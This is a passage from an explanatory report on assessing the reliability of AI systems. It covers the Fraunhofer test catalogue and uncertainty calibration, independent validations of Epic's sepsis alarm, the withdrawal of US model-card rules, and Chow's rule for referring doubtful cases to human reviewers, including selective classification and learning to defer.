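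The system should not try to answer when an input is beyond what it can handle. The area called "intercepting errors at model level" deals with such inputs, for example a voice command in an unexpected language, which a voice assistant could mistake for an order to buy something. The evidence is tests with data from outside the domain and a table that pairs each kind of foreign input with a response, such as handing control to the user. Developers often cannot list every foreign input in advance. In that case, they remove part of the data, retrain the model without it and check whether the system flags the removed part as unfamiliar. This is a practical test for the problem of the unknown tumour type.

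Uncertainty estimation concerns whether the system's stated confidence is realistic and usable. It matters most to whether a system can detect its own doubtful outputs, and its steps are detailed below.

Control of dynamics covers changes after release. Face recognition systems built before the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, later had to cope with masks. The developer must set intervals for re-testing and thresholds that trigger a new evaluation. A system that detects road users might need a yearly check on whether it recognises new types, such as e-scooter riders. After any retraining, someone must check that the model still performs well on the old data, if those data are still relevant.

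### Transparency as a testable property

Wing warned that transparency may never be formally defined. The catalogue makes transparency testable by dividing it into narrower properties that depend on who needs the information.

The developer must explain to users and affected people how the system works and how it arrives at individual outputs. A chart of the most influential blood values may help a doctor but mean nothing to the patient, so each group needs an explanation at its own level. The evidence can include a study in which people with roughly the same qualifications as the future users confirm that they understand the explanations. If the developer uses a model whose workings people cannot follow directly, such as a deep neural network, they must justify in the documentation why they did not choose a simpler one.

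Because an explanation can be easy to understand but false, the area on transparency for experts includes a check on whether the explanation reflects the model. For example, an image classifier may come with heat maps that colour the parts of a picture that supposedly led to the decision. The tester retrains the classifier on images with random labels, so that it learns nothing meaningful, and then regenerates the heat maps. If they look much the same, they probably just trace the edges of objects and don't show how the model decides.

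Auditability requires archived training and test data, records of model and software versions, and logs of inputs and outputs, to the extent that the use calls for them. With good records, an auditor can trace a past output or even reproduce it. Control of dynamics requires regular checks that the explanations still work, because retraining can make them less dependable. It also requires monitoring outside changes such as new laws.

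Some systems need little of this. The catalogue's example is a door that opens by face recognition. A human supervisor can see that the system has mistaken one person for another, and gains nothing from learning which facial features caused the error.

These tests measure whether explanations are faithful and comprehensible. None of the four areas requires a test of whether explanations help people make better decisions, even though a doctor could understand a heat map and still accept a wrong diagnosis.

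### Uncertainty estimation step by step

Poretschkin and colleagues warn that neural networks often report high confidence even when they are blatantly wrong. The requirements with codes beginning RE-R-UE address this problem.

The developer first examines whether a realistic uncertainty estimate would reduce the risks left over from the other areas. A system with a simple task in controlled surroundings may not need one, while a complex system in unpredictable surroundings is more likely to. A developer who leaves the estimate out must justify the omission in detail. This goes further than the AI Act, which does not require providers to address uncertainty estimation at all.

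If the system will provide an uncertainty estimate, the objectives must state its form, such as a probability or a set of levels like "certain" and "uncertain". The developer then chooses at least one metric and a target. The catalogue lists the ECE, the Brier score and the negative log-likelihood, which penalises a system more heavily the less probability it gave to the correct answer. The developer may use other metrics but must justify them.

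No metric on this list measures discrimination alone. A developer who chose only the ECE could meet the criterion with a system that reports the same confidence for every prediction. An assessor would do well to require a second metric that measures discrimination, such as the AUROC.

The developer can also name groups of cases for which the estimate should be equally good. A system that detects people might be over-confident about those in bright clothes and still meet its target on average. Naming groups is optional, but the tests must cover any that the developer names.

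The developer next chooses a method of producing the estimate, such as an ensemble or Monte Carlo dropout, and records its advantages and disadvantages. If the raw confidences are too high or too low, the developer can add a correction based on past cases. Testing must then use data that was not used for either the training or the correction. Otherwise, a good result might only show that the correction fits the cases it was based on.

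Finally, if high uncertainty is supposed to trigger a response, such as an alarm or a handover to a person, testers must deliberately set off that response under real conditions, because even perfect calibration is no use if the response fails.

### A production line, from requirement to verdict

The catalogue illustrates this area with a factory checking its finished products. Inspection by experts is expensive, while an AI system using sensor data is less reliable. The factory can use an uncertainty estimate to decide which products to inspect more closely. The estimate should be good enough to avoid "too many rejected products" and too much testing. The catalogue gives no more detail, so all the numbers in the rest of this example are invented.

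Suppose the factory makes metal parts, most with a matt finish and some polished. A camera system judges each part good or faulty, with a confidence of 0.99 or 0.70. Parts with a confidence below 0.95 go to inspectors, who for simplicity are always right. The factory sets these limits for every 10,000 parts:

- at most 500 parts sent to the inspectors, who have no time for more
- at most 100 good parts scrapped
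- at most 50 faulty parts shipped
- an ECE of at most 0.02, both overall and for each finish

The limit on faulty parts shipped goes beyond the catalogue's requirement. Without this limit, the system could avoid both scrap and inspections by passing every part with high confidence.

The factory tests the system on 10,000 parts not used for training or calibration. Experts inspect all of them to establish which verdicts are correct.

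| Finish | Confidence | Parts | Correct verdicts | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matt | 0.99 | 8,600 | 8,514 | 99% |
| Matt | 0.70 | 400 | 280 | 70% |
| Polished | 0.99 | 950 | 893 | 94% |
| Polished | 0.70 | 50 | 35 | 70% |

Across both finishes, 9,407 of the 9,550 verdicts given with 0.99 confidence are correct, or 98.5%. The overall ECE is about 0.005, well within the limit. For polished parts alone, it is 0.95 × (0.99 − 0.94), or about 0.048, more than twice the limit. The system therefore fails, although its overall figures for ECE, inspections, scrap and shipped faults are all within their limits. Of the 45 faulty parts it ships, 37 are polished.

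The simplest repair is to relabel the 0.99 confidence for polished parts as 0.94. If a fresh sample shows the same pattern, the calibration error disappears. But 0.94 is below the cut-off, so all 1,000 polished parts now go to the inspectors along with 400 matt ones, which is nearly three times as many parts as they can handle. The relabelled confidence is accurate, but it does not separate right verdicts on polished parts from wrong ones well enough.

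The factory then installs a second lamp to reduce reflections, retrains the model and tests it on another 10,000 parts.

| Per 10,000 parts | Limit | First test | After relabelling | With second lamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sent to inspectors | 500 | 450 | 1,400 | 480 |
| Good parts scrapped | 100 | 98 | 78 | 86 |
| Faulty parts shipped | 50 | 45 | 8 | 18 |
| ECE, all parts | 0.02 | 0.005 | 0 | 0.001 |
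| ECE, matt parts | 0.02 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ECE, polished parts | 0.02 | 0.048 | 0 | 0.009 |

The system now meets every target, but the factory still has to test the response to low-confidence predictions. Its engineers send 50 parts that they know will get low confidence down the line in quick succession. The mechanical arm that should push them towards the inspectors misses three because it has not swung back in time. This is another fail, caused by a fault that no calibration metric could have revealed. When the engineers space the parts further apart, the arm diverts all 50, and the factory can record a pass.

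### Attempts to apply such schemes

The catalogue's foreword mentions successful pilot assessments with companies but gives no results. More is public about a Swiss certification scheme. Forster, Schilling and colleagues, in *AI Assessment in Practice*, describe how they developed it with the certification company CertX. They presented it at SAIA 2024, a symposium on AI assessment. The scheme draws on 38 laws, standards and guidelines, including the Fraunhofer catalogue. (Two of the catalogue's authors also helped to edit the symposium's proceedings, so this is not an entirely independent endorsement.)

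The scheme has 139 objectives and 260 "means of compliance", which are ways to show that a system meets them. Reliability has 36 objectives and 105 means of compliance, almost three for each. Human oversight has 62 objectives but only 65 means, about one for each. This fits the team's admission that oversight is difficult to automate and lacks established methods and metrics.

When a developer changes the model's code or data, software automatically retrains the model and repeats the tests, which makes regular re-testing much more practical. Forster and colleagues tried their workflow on two systems, one that classifies skin lesions and one that detects vehicles on construction sites. They conclude that these trials demonstrate the scheme's effectiveness, but they report no test scores, so readers cannot tell whether either system would have earned a certificate.

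*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) breaks the Act's requirements down into 66 verification activities. Only 13 are tests, including a review of the model's calibration. The rest are "controls", which are checks on procedures, documents or safeguards. Handing over to a person after a failure comes under controls, so an assessor could confirm that a mechanism exists without ever triggering it. The Fraunhofer catalogue is stricter on this point.

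The team applied its list to software for detecting cyberattacks on the internal networks of vehicles, in a project with the Swedish manufacturer Scania. When the software has low confidence in a detection, it alerts a person, who has to verify it. The entry on calibration is less convincing because it lists only confidence intervals for the performance metrics and thresholds that engineers can adjust, neither of which shows whether the confidence scores are well calibrated. Calibration curves would show this and are included elsewhere in the evidence to provide, but Buscemi and colleagues publish no results and set no pass marks.

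The catalogue's closest successor is Germany's MISSION KI quality standard. VDE, the German electrical engineering association, announced the standard and an online testing portal in a November 2025 press release, *Verifiable AI quality*. According to VDE (2025), Fraunhofer IAIS helped to develop the standard, along with the consultancy PwC Germany and two testing organisations. The Fraunhofer catalogue is one of three main sources for the test criteria, according to the standard's entry in the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*. The standard breaks six abstract values down into criteria, indicators and "observables", which an assessor can check directly.

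VDE tells prospective customers that an assessment starts with the damage a malfunction could cause and ends with a report on how far the system meets the requirements. VDE's *VCIO based description of systems for AI trustworthiness characterisation*, another of the standard's sources, also sets no minimum requirements, but companies and public bodies can add their own.

MISSION KI's standard is voluntary and covers only systems below the high-risk threshold. A shop could use it for software that recommends clothes but not for a tool that ranks job applicants. For high-risk uses, the harmonised standards under the AI Act will matter more.

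### Whether better metrics make a system reliable

These schemes are useful only if better test results lead to more reliable systems. *Why Improving AI Reliability Metrics May Not Lead to Reliability*, the CSET report on the Stanford experiments, questions whether they do. Each metric captures one aspect of reliability under the conditions of one test, and raising one score usually did little to improve the others. This is a serious problem for certification, because a developer who needs to reach a target will work on whatever the target measures, and the system may remain just as fragile in other ways.

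The catalogue can answer part of this objection. Poretschkin and colleagues warn against optimising for a single metric and recommend using as many different metrics as possible. The catalogue's risk areas also cover all five of the Stanford group's tests. Tests on familiar images fall under standard cases, tests on slightly different or deliberately altered images mostly under robustness, tests on unknown tumour types under interception, and calibration under uncertainty estimation. A developer who improves one score and neglects the rest would have to record the shortfalls. The catalogue also goes beyond laboratory tests of a model by requiring tests of the whole application under real conditions and further checks after release.

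Using more metrics does not fully answer the objection, because the right ones may still be missing, and conditions may arise in a factory or hospital that nobody thought to include in the application domain. Poretschkin and colleagues acknowledge that no description of the domain is complete. The best evidence would be a comparison of failure rates in actual use between systems that passed an assessment and similar unassessed systems. Neither the Swiss trials nor the Scania project includes such a comparison, so they do not show how much a pass lowers the risk of failure.

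## The Epic sepsis alarm: claimed accuracy against independent testing

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which the body's organs begin to fail. It contributes to about one in three deaths in US hospitals. Early antibiotics and fluids improve the odds of survival, so a program that detected sepsis a few hours before the staff did would be valuable. In 2018 Epic Systems, whose electronic record software runs in more than half of US hospitals, released a model meant to do this. The Epic Sepsis Model uses the data in a patient's record to calculate a score from 0 to 100 several times an hour, and alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold the hospital has chosen.

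Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model with little evidence beyond Epic's own figures. Epic had developed it on data from three unnamed health care organisations. The company's information sheet gave the model's accuracy as 76% to 83%, according to TechTarget's *Data Questions Sepsis Prediction Models, Predictive Analytics*. These figures are AUROC values of 0.76 to 0.83, which measure how well the score ranks patients with sepsis above patients without it. The article wrongly treats them as the share of sepsis patients that the model finds.

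### The test at Michigan

External validation means testing a finished model on data from places that did not supply its development data. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis model this way in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They used records of 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system, between December 2018 and October 2019.

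A patient counted as having sepsis if the record met either of two definitions. One was the surveillance criteria of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The other required a diagnostic code for sepsis, two signs of body-wide inflammation and one sign of organ failure, all within six hours. By this standard, sepsis occurred in 2,552 hospital stays, or 7%.

The AUROC was 0.63, where 0.5 is chance, and calibration was poor. At the hospital's alert threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays (18% of the total) but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (67%). Doctors had already given timely antibiotics in 660 of the 843 cases it flagged, so the alarm might have made a difference for the other 183 patients, about one for every 38 flagged stays.

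### How the threshold and the sepsis rate shape the alarm

The alarm caught 843 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, a sensitivity of 33%. Of the 6,971 patients it flagged, 843 had sepsis, a positive predictive value of 12%. Flagging the same share of patients (18%) at random would have caught 18% of the cases, with a positive predictive value of 7%, so the model did less than twice as well as random flagging on both measures.

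A hospital can raise one fraction by moving the threshold, but doing so lowers the other. The middle row below shows Michigan's results. The other two rows are invented but roughly match what a model with an AUROC of 0.63 would produce.

| Threshold | Sepsis cases caught | Sepsis cases missed | False alarms | Stays flagged | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 1,531 | 1,021 | 14,361 | 41% | 10% |
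| 6, as at Michigan | 843 | 1,709 | 6,128 | 18% | 12% |
| Higher | 383 | 2,169 | 2,154 | 7% | 15% |

None of these thresholds makes a good alarm. At the lower threshold, staff would have to check two in every five patients, and at the higher one, the alarm would miss 85% of sepsis cases.

Positive predictive value also depends on how common sepsis is. Suppose another hospital uses the model with the same sensitivity and the same false alarm rate among patients without sepsis, but only 2% of its patients develop sepsis. In 10,000 stays, the model would catch 66 of 200 cases and raise about 1,670 false alarms. Fewer than 4% of its alarms would be correct, although the model would be no worse. A buyer cannot work out from the AUROC alone how many alarms nurses will get.

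### Why Epic's figures were higher

In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepted Epic's analysis but objected to its definition of sepsis, which relied on billing codes. The NHLBI, the federal heart, lung and blood institute that summarised the study, describes Epic's definition as based on sepsis-related treatment and care. On either description, the definition depended on what staff had done or recorded, so a model could score well by following their decisions.

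Timing made this worse. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, examined 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan, 3,766 of them with sepsis. They took each patient's highest score up to each of three cut-off points. The strictest cut-off allowed only scores from before the patient met the sepsis criteria and before staff had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, any of which suggests that staff already suspected sepsis.

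| Scores included | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the criteria and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The same model can look strong or useless on the same patients, depending on the time up to which its predictions are counted. Researchers attribute this to label leakage, in which information about the outcome gets into the data used to predict it. Epic's model used antibiotic orders as an input, so its score could rise because a doctor had already recognised the infection. In 85% of the sepsis stays, the first sign of treatment came before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis.

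Part of the fall occurs because any model has less data to use early in a stay. To check this, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but no doctors' orders. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51 between the second and third cut-offs. The Epic model's AUROC fell further, from 0.62 to 0.47, which fits the suspicion that it had been relying on doctors' orders.

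The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of nine hospitals in which the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. A hospital with many cancer patients therefore had reason to worry, but it could not compare its patients with those used to develop the model, because Epic had not named the three organisations that supplied the data.

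The alarm also did not indicate which scores to doubt. Kamran and colleagues note that it produced only a single risk score for each patient, with no measure of uncertainty. Such a measure might not have helped much with this fault, since all the models in an ensemble could have learned to base their scores on the antibiotics.

### Epic's reply and the second version

Epic disputed the 2021 findings. Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that the company argued a higher threshold would suit physicians and nurses. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms but missed even more cases, and Michigan's threshold of 6 was within the range of 5 to 8 that Epic recommended. The choice of threshold does not affect the AUROC of 0.63, which summarises performance across all thresholds.

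Epic then rebuilt the model and released version 2 in 2022. The new version uses an ensemble of decision trees instead of a fairly simple regression formula, and hospitals can tune it on data from their own past patients. It defines sepsis by Sepsis-3, a standard clinical definition that requires a suspected infection and worsening organ function.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest independent test so far. It covers 227,091 emergency visits and hospital stays at four health systems, all of which had tuned the model first. The old version ran silently on the same patients. To compare the sites, the team set each one's threshold to catch 60% of the sepsis cases in the analysis.

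| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the analysis | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

Version 2 performed better than the old model, whose AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, at every site and threshold. This time the developer's own figures, 0.83 to 0.86, were in line with the independent ones. Version 2 also passed a kind of test that the old model had failed, with AUROCs between 0.80 and 0.90 when the team counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test.

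Even so, at least 74% of the patients the alarm flagged did not have sepsis, and staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts to find one case that began within the next 12 hours. MetroHealth had the best AUROC but a lower positive predictive value than Oregon, because sepsis was much rarer among its patients. Thresholds varied so widely between hospitals that none could safely copy another's.

Epic advises against relying on scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available yet, so the team left out patients who met the sepsis criteria in that time without one (bottom row of the table). Identifying cases the model cannot score reliably is sensible, but someone else then has to catch them. If the excluded cases at Michigan count as missed, the model caught about 42% of all sepsis cases there, not 60%.

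Under Sepsis-3, a patient has a suspected infection only once staff have ordered a culture and given antibiotics, so an alarm that prompts those steps can help make its own prediction correct. The team could not fully remove this circularity, but sepsis rates did not rise after the switch to version 2, which suggests that the effect was small. The study did not measure whether the alarm saved lives.

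*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found that several Epic prediction tools generally performed worse in real hospitals than in the company's own tests, with large differences between sites. Epic replied, in a statement to the journalist Anuja Vaidya, that most of the underlying studies concerned its first-generation models. It also pointed to the four-system study and said that it already advises customers to validate and customise its tools locally, which is good advice but leaves the checking to hospitals.

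### The disclosure rule and its removal

For a short time, US rules gave hospitals some help with this. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), a federal agency, certifies electronic record software. Certification is voluntary for developers, but hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes. The HTI-1 rule added requirements for predictive tools supplied with such software, which developers had to meet from 31 December 2024, according to JD Supra's *Understanding ONC's Health AI Transparency and Risk Management Regulatory Framework*.

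Developers had to give users 31 facts about each tool, which the agency called "source attributes" and most people called a model card. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists the main ones: the tool's developer and funder, intended use and patients, known risks, training data, validation process, performance and maintenance plans. Developers also had to carry out risk management. Much of this resembles the instructions for use that Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires.

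In December 2025 ONC proposed to abolish the model cards as part of HTI-5, a wider deregulation. It cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's policy of deregulating AI, as Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability* explains. The proposal would have removed 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria. ONC removed only 14 in the final rule of 26 October 2026, but it still abolished the model cards, as Pennic (2026) reported in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*. The rule also removes the risk management duty. Under the timetable in ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), the changes take effect between 27 December 2026 and 1 January 2027, about two years after the duties began.

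A model card in 2018 could have warned hospitals about the sepsis alarm. If it had disclosed that the developer defined sepsis from billing codes and that the inputs included antibiotic orders, a careful reader might have asked whether the model was predicting sepsis or just detecting its treatment. A description of the training patients would have helped a cancer centre judge whether they resembled its own. ONC's complaint about clinical utility is partly justified if it means that a nurse answering an alarm will not read 31 facts first, but a hospital committee could use those facts to decide whether to buy the tool or where to set the threshold.

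The card would not have shown the AUROC of 0.63. Epic was already giving customers a performance figure, which was defensible under Epic's own definition of sepsis. Someone had to compare the model's scores with the outcomes of Michigan's patients to learn how it performed there.

Publishing test results does not ensure that hospitals act on them. By August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, 731 hospitals in 95 organisations were using version 2, according to figures that Epic gave to Wong, Currey and colleagues. More than 100 organisations were still using the original version.

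## Chow's rule for character recognition: when to refer a doubtful case to a person

In the 1950s, engineers were building machines to read numbers printed in magnetic ink on cheques and other business documents. Smudges and poor printing caused mistakes, so the machines needed a way to reject an unclear character and leave it to a person. In 1957, C. K. Chow of the office-machine company Burroughs worked out when a machine should reject a character. Chow returned to the subject at IBM in 1970. The collection *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977) reprints both papers.

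In the 1957 design, a read head turns the magnetised character into an electrical signal. For each possible character, the machine calculates the expected loss from giving that answer. A "rejection channel" calculates the expected loss from giving no answer, and the machine chooses the option with the smallest expected loss. The designer sets the losses in advance and can make some mistakes count more than others. For example, reading a 4 as an asterisk may be less serious than reading it as a 9.

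### Deriving the rule

If all errors cost the same, the rule is simple. Let p be the probability that the machine's best answer is right, E the cost of an error and R the cost of a review by a person. A correct answer costs nothing and, for now, the reviewer is always right. The expected cost is (1 − p)E if the machine decides and R if it refers the case. Referring is therefore cheaper when:

(1 − p)E > R, or p < 1 − R/E

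Suppose a misread cheque costs a bank $40 and a clerk's check costs $1. The threshold is 1 − 1/40 = 0.975. A reading with a 0.96 probability of being correct goes to the clerk, because accepting it would cost $1.60 on average. One with a probability of 0.99 is accepted without a check, at an average cost of $0.40.

The ratio R/E also limits the machine's error rate on the readings it keeps, because each of them has at most a 2.5% chance of being wrong. Close to the threshold, the bank would have to refer about 40 more readings to prevent one more error.

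Further improvements become more and more expensive. One of Chow's examples has two equally common classes whose measurements follow overlapping bell curves. If the centres of the curves are two standard deviations apart, the 1970 formulas give these results for 1,000 cases:

| Refer when p is below | Cases referred | Errors left |
|---|---|---|
| No referral | 0 | 159 |
| 0.75 | 265 | 61 |
| 0.90 | 521 | 18 |
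| 0.95 | 675 | 7 |

The first 265 referrals prevent 98 errors, but the last 154 prevent only 11.

Chow assumed that the machine had the true probabilities. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. The rule tolerates some imprecision because, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out, the system only needs to determine which side of the threshold p is on. In the bank's case, mistaking 0.98 for 0.999 would not affect whether the system refers the case to a person, but mistaking 0.96 for 0.98 would.

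A similar rule works for numerical predictions. If the penalty for a mistake is the square of the error, the system should answer only when its predicted variance is no greater than the penalty for abstaining, according to *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification* (2026).

### A reviewer who makes mistakes

Real reviewers are sometimes wrong. If the reviewer errs at rate h, a referral costs R plus an expected hE for the reviewer's mistakes, so the machine should refer a case when:

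(1 − p)E > R + hE, or p < 1 − h − R/E

The threshold falls by h, the person's error rate. If the bank's clerk misreads 2% of the characters, the threshold drops from 0.975 to 0.955, so the reading with a probability of 0.96 is no longer referred. In a yes-or-no decision, the more likely answer always has a probability of at least 0.5, so referral is never worthwhile if h + R/E is more than 0.5.

### Dividing 1,000 cases between a machine and a reviewer

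Suppose a machine working alone would get 50 of 1,000 cases wrong and a reviewer would get 20 wrong. If the machine decides only the 700 cases with its highest confidence scores, it makes 3 errors (0.43%). It refers the other 300 to the reviewer, who gets 2% of them wrong, adding 6 errors.

| Who decides | Machine's errors | Reviewer's errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 50 | 0 | 50 |
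| Reviewer alone | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Machine keeps its 700 surest cases | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Machine keeps 700 cases at random | 35 | 6 | 41 |

The machine and the reviewer together make fewer errors than either would alone, and the reviewer handles only 300 cases. Nearly all of this gain depends on choosing the right 300. If the machine's confidence were unrelated to its accuracy, the 700 cases it kept would contain about 35 errors. Chow's rule could not then divide the work, because every case would have the same p of 0.95 and the rule would refer all of them or none.

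Self-assessed uncertainty is central to automation mainly because, if a person had to look at all 1,000 cases to find the doubtful ones, the machine would save no work. The recruiters with time to read only 200 of 2,000 applications have the same problem. A second program could sort the cases, but it too would have to estimate where the first is likely to be wrong.

The argument depends on several conditions:

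- The machine's errors must be concentrated among its low-confidence cases. In the example, 47 of the 50 are among the 300 it refers.
- The threshold must be in the right place. Confidence that ranks the cases well but is too high throughout would keep too many of them, unless someone sets the threshold using past results.
- The reviewer must be good at the hard cases. If all 20 of the reviewer's mistakes fall among the 300 referred cases, the total is 23, which is worse than the reviewer working alone.
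- There must be enough reviewers, and they must have time to act. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, imagine a driving system that alerts the human driver to take over, "hopefully not sleeping at that time".
- The costs must reflect the actual harm. If the 3 errors the machine keeps are missed cancers and the other 47 are false alarms, a simple count of errors is misleading.
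- The cases in use must resemble those on which someone tested the machine and set the threshold.

### Risk-coverage curves

The usual test of such a system plots its error rate against its coverage:

coverage = cases kept / all cases

selective risk = errors among the cases kept / cases kept

The machine in the example has a coverage of 70% and a selective risk of 0.43%. Each threshold gives a pair of such figures, and the pairs together form the risk-coverage curve. To draw it, testers take cases with known answers that were not used in training and sort them by the machine's confidence in its answers, highest first. They then go down the list, recalculating the error rate as they add each case.

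If confidence is uninformative, the curve is roughly a flat line at 5%. With a perfect ordering, all 950 correct answers come first, so the error rate stays at zero up to 95% coverage and then rises to 5%. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, call the distance between a real system's curve and this ideal curve the selective classification gap. At 70% coverage, the gap in the example is 0.43 percentage points.

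A stricter threshold does not always lower the error rate. According to *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), it cannot raise the error rate if the answers just below any new threshold are wrong at least as often, on average, as those above it. This condition is weaker than calibration.

Researchers often summarise the curve by the area under it, but Rabanser and Papernot note that this measure favours models that are already accurate at full coverage. A hospital with enough staff to review 30% of its cases should look at the curve at 70% coverage.

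The curve also helps when nobody can quantify the harm of an error. The user can set a maximum error rate and find the highest coverage that meets it, without estimating E and R. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) calls this the bounded-improvement model.

### Answering only when every possible rule agrees

*On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) studies how far a system can lower its error rate by abstaining, including the extreme case where it must never be wrong. The theory assumes that the data contain no noise and that the learner starts with a set of candidate rules, one of which is always right. Training eliminates every rule that conflicts with an example. The system then answers only if all the remaining rules agree. The correct rule is always among them, so every answer is right.

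Suppose a factory's parts are faulty if they weigh more than a certain limit, a whole number of grams that the system doesn't know. The heaviest good part in the training data weighs 50 grams and the lightest faulty one weighs 54, so the limit could be 50, 51, 52 or 53 grams. The system passes parts of up to 50 grams, rejects those of 54 or more and abstains on parts of 51, 52 or 53 grams.

No other strategy that guarantees zero error can answer more cases. With a finite set of rules, the guaranteed limit on the share of cases refused shrinks in proportion to 1/m, where m is the number of training examples, whatever the distribution of the data. With an infinite set, there is no such guarantee in general. Even for rules that draw a straight boundary between two classes, El-Yaniv and Wiener construct data on which a system that must never be wrong has to refuse every case. They also show that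 coverage can be high on more favourable data, such as mixtures of bell curves.

The theory is fragile because a single mislabelled example can eliminate the correct rule. Wiener and El-Yaniv (2011), in *Agnostic Selective Classification*, drop the assumption that one rule is always right. Their system is designed to perform as well as the best available rule, and under certain conditions it abstains less often as the data grow. The exact method is hard to compute, so they use an approximation. *Selective Prediction from Agreement* (2026) develops a related method that often makes few errors on the cases it answers, but may reach a lower maximum coverage than less cautious methods.

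### A threshold with a guaranteed error rate

Geifman and El-Yaniv take a more practical approach that works with an already trained network and any score that ranks its answers. In their main tests, the score is simply the highest probability in the network's output. The user chooses a target error rate and a small probability δ that the guarantee may fail. The procedure is as follows:

1. Sort a set of cases with known answers by confidence.
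2. Try a threshold, and count the n cases above it and the k errors among them.
3. Calculate an upper bound b on the true error rate.
4. If b is below the target, lower the threshold to keep more cases. Otherwise raise it. Repeat, halving the range of possible thresholds each time.

The bound b is the solution of this equation, where s is the number of thresholds the procedure tries:

Σ C(n, j) × bʲ × (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ/s, summed over j from 0 to k

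The left side is the probability of seeing k errors or fewer if the true error rate were b. Dividing δ by s allows for the chance that one of several thresholds looks good by luck.

The observed error rate for the 700 cases with 3 errors is 0.43%. With δ at 5%, the bound is about 1.1% if the developer fixed the threshold in advance, and about 1.6% if the procedure searched through 10 thresholds, as it would with 1,000 cases. A hospital that wanted a guarantee of 0.5% would need many more test cases.

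Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the procedure, with δ at 0.1%, on standard collections of photographs, including CIFAR-10, which has 10 kinds of object, and ImageNet, which has 1,000. In one version of the ImageNet test, an answer counts as correct if the right label is among the network's top five guesses.

| Test | Target error rate | Share of images answered | Error rate on those |
|---|---|---|---|
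| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 79% | 0.9% |
| ImageNet, one guess | 2% | 26% | 1.6% |
| ImageNet, five guesses | 2% | 59% | 1.9% |

The method met all three targets, but in the hardest test it left almost three-quarters of the images for someone else.

The guarantee assumes that the test cases are independent and come from the same distribution as the cases in use. It applies to the average over all the cases kept, so the error rate could be much higher for one group, as with the polished parts in the factory example. It does not require a good confidence score, but with a very poor one the bound may be well above the target.

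### Learning to defer

So far, the reviewer has been equally reliable on every case. In practice, a radiologist may be excellent at finding fractures but poor at spotting a rare tumour. Learning to defer takes this into account by letting the reviewer's error rate and the cost of review depend on the case, x:

refer when p(x) < 1 − h(x) − R(x)/E

Suppose a machine has an 80% chance of being right about each of two scans. The radiologist has a 99% chance of being right about the first but only a 70% chance with the second, which is badly blurred. If review costs almost nothing, the machine should refer the first scan and classify the second itself, even though it is equally likely to be right about either.

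Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, train a classifier together with a "rejector" that decides whether the classifier or the expert handles each case. The training data include samples of the expert's decisions. According to *Towards Unbiased and Accurate Deferral to Multiple Experts* (2021), training the two separately can work badly because the classifier does not adapt to the experts. If fractures always go to an expert, for instance, the classifier can specialise in other cases.

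The method can also choose among several experts. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) tested this with three groups of human image labels, after the researchers had added errors to them. Each group was right 43% to 45% of the time on average, but the system was much more accurate on the cases it referred because it sent them to the more suitable group.

Predicting a reviewer's performance is harder outside the laboratory. *Designing Closed Human-in-the-loop Deferral Pipelines* (2022) points out that reviewers may have information the machine lacks, so a model cannot simply learn to imitate them. A doctor, for example, may examine the patient. Reviewers also get tired. Zhang, Rosewarne and Nguyen (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, object that existing methods assume constant human performance. Their method models how accuracy changes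 with workload, and consistently outperformed the earlier methods in their experiments.

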